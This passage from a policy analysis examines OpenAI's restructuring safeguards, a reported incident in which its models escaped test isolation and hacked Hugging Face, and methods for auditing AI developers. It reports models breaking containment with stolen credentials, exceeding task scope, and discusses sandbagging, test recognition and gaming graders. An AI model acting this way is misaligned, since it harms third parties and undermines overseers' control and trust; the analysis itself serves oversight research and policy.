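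Delaware obtained nearly the same safety terms. Its announcement lists the rule that directors consider only the mission, the committee's power to halt releases, the second independent director and advance notice of major changes, but no promise about headquarters. Delaware may still have the stronger legal position because the nonprofit's directors owe their duties under Delaware law. Even without a penalty clause, the state could argue that committee members had failed in those duties if they approved a dangerous model to protect profits.

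Both states also made the company adopt OpenAI's Charter as a statement of its principles. The Charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This is the only term that could slow a race between developers. But the company only has to publish the Charter, and Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

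### Two boards with mostly the same directors

In the merger cases, selling a whole business usually worked because the buyer had its own reasons to compete. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, lacks that independence from the company it controls. When the deal closed, every director but one sat on both boards.

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to appoint a second director who would not also serve the company. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a publicity move, because it came during the uproar over Hugging Face. But Christiano knows the subject well, and Not For Private Gain had said that appointing a director with relevant expertise would be a sign that OpenAI was taking its duties seriously.

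Still, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also serve the company, including two finance executives who joined in July. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but most of its voters would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues. The two directors who don't serve the company would need four of the other nine to vote with them to form a majority. The company's board also decides which of its directors count as independent of management.

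Even a director who serves only the Foundation faces a conflict. The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so a delay that lowers the company's value by $1bn costs the charity $260m. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would require growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this could reward speed over caution. A few months' delay would rarely decide whether OpenAI reaches a 15-year target, so the 26% stake probably creates the larger conflict. Under paragraph 8, directors are to disregard both financial interests.

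The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the safety committee properly, although the *OpenAI Report Card* says so in one of its complaints. The company must provide staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The committee can therefore get help if the board asks for it, but OpenAI would not break the memorandum by leaving the work to a few part-time directors.

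### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced so the tests would show the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

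Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack on 21 July. The immediate damage was limited, but a similar attack on a hospital or a power grid could have been far worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind the company has found.

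The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. But the committee also oversees safety and security practices during model development, which seems to include how the company isolates dangerous models during tests. Either it reviewed those arrangements and missed the weakness, or it never examined them closely. Part-time directors cannot inspect every test, but they could require approval for any test that removes safeguards from a model able to hack real systems.

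OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it now monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in August the company said it was slowing development and releases because of concerns about security and the models' behaviour. These steps are costly for a company competing with other developers. It is unclear whether the committee ordered them, approved them afterwards or played no part.

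The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the team still exists. The memorandum would not have prevented such a change, because it protects the committee's authority but not the staff whose work the committee relies on.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

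On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Agents had failed in a similar way in July, when they went beyond the test they were supposed to be taking.

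Withholding a finished model is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that the memorandum works. OpenAI's managers may have applied the company's own standards, in which case the committee's power was unnecessary. They may also have been responding to other pressure, since California was already investigating the company and Altman was due at the White House the next day to sign the safety accord.

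The committee's power matters most when managers want to release a model and the committee disagrees. No such disagreement seems to have become public, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to disclose one. A committee that never overrules managers might be highly effective, because they anticipate its objections and prepare for them, or it might approve whatever they propose. The attorney general could tell which is true by reading the committee's written reasons for each major release. Not For Private Gain recommended in 2025 that the states ask for such records.

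### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware then served its own subpoena, Baker reported on 2 November (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Two weeks later, California sued both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco.

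The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several serious allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.
- For weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
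- It misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring.
- It admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It answered subpoenas mainly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

California says that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face hack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

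OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

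The first part of this reply is partly right, since Anthropic's models also gained access to other organisations during tests. But the state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its precautions, and a competitor's similar accident does not rebut that accusation. OpenAI's reason for reducing the safeguards is reasonable, because a test with all of them in place would not show what a thief could do with the model. But reducing them makes reliable isolation more important. The subpoena allegation should be the easiest for a court to resolve, since it can compare what the state requested with what the company sent.

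### Why California used general law

The complaint's first page cites two California statutes, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, and neither depends on the memorandum. California could have brought these claims even if OpenAI had never restructured, and it could bring similar ones against a developer that had never been a charity.

The state has good reasons to sue under the general statutes rather than the memorandum. No paragraph of the memorandum requires OpenAI to keep its agents inside a test environment, so the state would have had to argue that the attack broke some broader promise about oversight. Under the general statutes, it can argue directly that OpenAI endangered and misled the public. It can also seek civil penalties, which the memorandum does not provide.

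Paragraph 18 of the memorandum is the term most relevant to the complaint. It requires OpenAI to give the state "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. If California is right that OpenAI withheld details of other incidents, the company may have broken that promise too. But the paragraph doesn't specify which information OpenAI must provide or how soon. A duty to report every loss of control within, say, three days would have been much easier to enforce, and the state might have learned of earlier escapes before the agents reached Hugging Face.

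At least the attorney general conceded little. He agreed not to object to the restructuring but reserved his other rights, whereas the FTC released Facebook from a wide range of past claims when it settled in 2019. The memorandum also says he relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, so he could try to reopen the restructuring if OpenAI had hidden something important. But a court would hesitate to undo it once investors had bought shares, as it would with a completed merger, so this threat is probably less useful than the lawsuit.

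The suit could give California the terms it failed to obtain in 2025. A settlement by consent decree could define how OpenAI must contain risky tests, require outside inspections and set a penalty for each violation. OpenAI has a reason to settle if it still wants to sell shares to the public, because an open case over its safety practices would worry investors. Facebook was in a similar position in 2011. But if the state accepts general promises to maintain "adequate" safeguards, a breach will be as hard to prove as it is now.

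### Did the terms preserve real power?

The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That fairly describes the boards, which still overlap almost completely. The campaigners also point to deals in which directors had a personal interest, including a $20bn contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and two colleagues held shares.

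Not For Private Gain's more favourable assessment from 2025 also holds up. It judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan because the nonprofit kept its approval over safety decisions and the power to appoint directors. This praise carries some weight because it comes from people who thought OpenAI should not have restructured at all. Christiano now belongs to a board whose committee can stop an OpenAI model, whereas under the first plan he would have joined a charity with no say over the company's models.

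The powers are therefore real, but there is little evidence that anyone has used them against the company's wishes. So far the memorandum has done more to prevent OpenAI from weakening its structure than to make its work safer. Preserving the structure is still useful, because a future board with more independent members could use the same powers without asking the states for anything new. The memorandum did little to help California respond to the Hugging Face attack.

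Few other developers can offer a state this kind of bargain. The attorneys general could ask for safety terms under charity law because safety was part of OpenAI's charitable purpose, and a developer that has always been an ordinary company has no such purpose. California could still improve its agreement with OpenAI through a small change. Its right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense now covers only corporate changes, and the state could seek to extend it to the release of a major new model and to any test that removes a model's safeguards. OpenAI would have to agree, but the lawsuit gives it a reason to do so.

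## Which AI safety practices an outsider can check

California could confirm from a public list that OpenAI had appointed a second independent director, but it had to subpoena the company to investigate how its models broke out of a test. Safety practices also vary widely in how easily an outsider can check them. Published documents are the easiest to check. The hardest thing to check is whether a model is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers intend. Even the developers cannot determine this with confidence.

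### Published frameworks and incident reports

A safety framework describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and most such efforts are voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Three US states have passed laws that make these frameworks compulsory for large developers.

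| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law covers developers with more than $500m in annual revenue and fines them up to $1m for a first violation, The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers.

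Anyone can check that a company has a safety framework, but it takes inside information to tell whether the company follows it. Judging the risk reports that some developers publish also takes inside information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the published text did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026).

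In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, which had access to the private version, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

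Incident reports have a different weakness because outsiders cannot see the ones a company fails to file. A victim may notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, and an employee may speak up if the law protects whistleblowers. But neither is likely to reveal an escape that the developer has missed. The Illinois audits will help most if auditors can search for unreported incidents. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the audits could repeat the failure of Facebook's first privacy assessments.

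### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. Higher levels require more access and rely less on trusting the developer.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model, through an interface; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $0.3m–$0.6m | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
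| 2. Moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, compute records, past decisions, staff | Months; $1m or more | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, the chips themselves, sites visited at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

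The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at these levels can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a determined fraud. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Even $5m a year is 0.025% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20bn. Secrecy and the shortage of qualified auditors are bigger problems. A shortage of auditors also held back security certification for military suppliers.

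Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer may run a well-protected public product alongside an internal version that has fewer safeguards and more access to the developer's systems. The public product can also change after the audit if the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.

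Companies also need a reason to submit to audits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that volunteer. A certified developer would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, which might improve their methods but would also tempt developers to pick the most lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against this. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would have someone other than the developer pay the auditor, which would remove part of the temptation.

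### Information security

Security is probably the easiest internal practice to check, because the methods already exist. An assessor can see who has access to a model's weights, read login records, visit data centres and hire people to try to break in. Accredited firms do similar work for cloud companies that sell to the US government. A lock also works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, while an AI model may behave differently during a test.

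A security audit can still mislead if it covers the wrong systems. A company may protect its public product well but leave its research systems and the model weights stored on them exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. A foreign intelligence service might also break in where a hired team failed. Assessors also need to check that models cannot get out, since the attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's test environment.

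### Compute

An outsider can use a company's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use to estimate how much compute it has, but needs internal records to find out how much of that compute went into training. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust, because accounting for it reliably is technically difficult.

To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor would need very accurate records of how a company uses its chips. As a rough calculation, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Belfield's licensing plan, would keep 100,000 chips busy for 29 days. A company with a million chips could finish it in three days, using about 0.8% of its yearly capacity, so an error of less than 1% in the records could hide the run. The company could also record training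 as work for customers. If it rents its chips, the auditor can compare its records with the data-centre operator's, but a developer that owns its data centres controls all the evidence.

Researchers have proposed building the check into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a system that would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which monitors how the chip is used.
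2. This processor produces statements that others can verify, for example that the chip has taken no part in a training run above an agreed limit. It could also block forbidden work.
3. An international body keeps a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, so that inspectors can look for chips that are missing.

An inspector could then check a claim about training without relying on the developer's records. But everyone involved would have to trust the second processor. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security chips to be too weak, partly because manufacturers rush products to market. They suggest that rival countries could design a new processor together, or each supply one and have the device lock itself if the two processors give different results. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, and governments would need to manage chips already in use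 without the device.

None of these hardware checks is ready, and Brundage and colleagues include them only at their highest level. Even with a perfect system for establishing what a chip had done, the government would still have to decide which training was safe.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Governments and private groups already test models for dangerous abilities. CAISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered hacking, deception and planning laboratory work.

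If a model writes a working attack in a test, it can clearly do so. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the tester may not have found the right instructions or tools, or the model might have deliberately done badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The tester also needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards, such as the versions OpenAI was testing in July.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before releasing new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A government's conditions could likewise require safeguards unless tests rule out the danger. The developer would then have a reason to pay for better tests.

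Good tests are becoming harder to make. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the time horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow tenfold in a year, and testers would need tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Paying one expert $100 an hour to attempt such a task, as a baseline for the model, would cost $27,000. A condition that names a particular test could be out of date within months.

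### Models used inside the company

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The problem arose in models still under development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it offers evaluations at that stage, but the facts of the attack support it.

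To judge how well a company oversees its internal models, an outsider needs to see monitoring records, know who can use which model, and talk to staff. Only the company can currently make this possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot early in 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since accepted *embedded assessors*, outsiders who work inside the company.

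Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

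A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main terms |
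|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no results about internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run; later, OpenAI's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
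| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. The AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

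The limits on conversation matter because employees can point an assessor to problems that the company's documents leave out. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because the model mainly responsible for the July attack was one of these. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee, which can halt a release, will have evidence that did not come from OpenAI's managers.

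Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, so it avoids the commercial pressure on Facebook's assessor. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and has yet to settle the terms of a larger assessment planned for 2027. Transluce therefore has some reason to be tactful if it wants to return. It has partly protected itself by reserving the right to publish which requests OpenAI refused.

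### Who controls what the public learns

Both companies said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence, but in private talks they sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They reasonably fear that an assessor might carry trade secrets to a rival, but the information a rival would want most is often what a reader needs to judge the risk.

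Much of the evidence that outsiders need to assess AI risk can also be useful to a company's competitors. In METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could speed up other developers. In METR's report on four companies that spring, redactions had made little difference to the conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. As AI research becomes more automated, the details will probably become more valuable to competitors, and companies will want to withhold more of them.

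METR at least had the right to disclose that the redactions were important. Apollo and Transluce obtained similar rights from OpenAI. A government could go further and require developers to let assessors send an unredacted report to a regulator. This would harm a developer much less than publication would, if the regulator could keep the report secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors may, when a company refuses access without a good reason.

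### Whether a model is aligned

Assessors test whether a model is aligned by giving it chances to misbehave, reading its written reasoning and studying its internal workings. All three methods are imperfect, and the first is becoming less reliable as models learn to detect tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reports that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

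Let m be the chance, before a test, that a model is misaligned, and let g be the chance that a misaligned model would pass. If an aligned model always passes, then the chance that a model is misaligned after it has passed is

m × g ÷ (m × g + 1 − m)

Suppose m is 10%, and a misaligned model always behaves well when it recognises a test but fails four times out of five when it doesn't.

| How often it recognises the test | Chance that it passes (g) | Chance that it is misaligned, given a pass |
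|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 3.0% |
| 96% | 96.8% | 9.7% |

A pass removes more than two-thirds of the suspicion in the first case but almost none in the second. Repeating the test many times would help little if the model recognised nearly every version.

The institute's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 would behave worse in real use. A model can suspect that it is being tested without being sure, and if it were just as suspicious during ordinary work, it would have the same reason to behave well there. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from real use. Testing is still worthwhile because a failed test remains strong evidence of a problem, even though a pass has become less reassuring.

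Assessors can avoid part of the problem by studying what models did when nobody was testing them. Apollo plans to examine records of OpenAI's internal use for attempts to subvert safeguards, and METR will search the training run for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Training records can be revealing. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as training continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what a user asked for. But these methods depend on the company keeping complete records and on models leaving readable signs of what they are doing.

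### Checks that do not rely on the model's behaviour

Even if nobody can confirm that a model is aligned, a government can require precautions that would limit the damage from a misaligned one. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether a release waited for approval, who could copy the weights and how much compute a project used. The results of these checks do not depend on whether the model can recognise a test. At level 2, for example, an auditor would repeat some of the company's evaluations and confirm that managers had followed the release procedure.

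A company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, much as T-Mobile could meet its duties while Dish failed. A capable model might also interfere with the evidence. In July, OpenAI's models broke into some of the company's own research systems. Auditors therefore need records that the models cannot reach, and probably copies held outside the company.

The condition should cover how strong a precaution is, as well as whether it exists. An inspector could try to break out of a developer's test environment before the developer puts a model inside. If someone had done this at OpenAI in June, they might have found the weakness before OpenAI's agents did.
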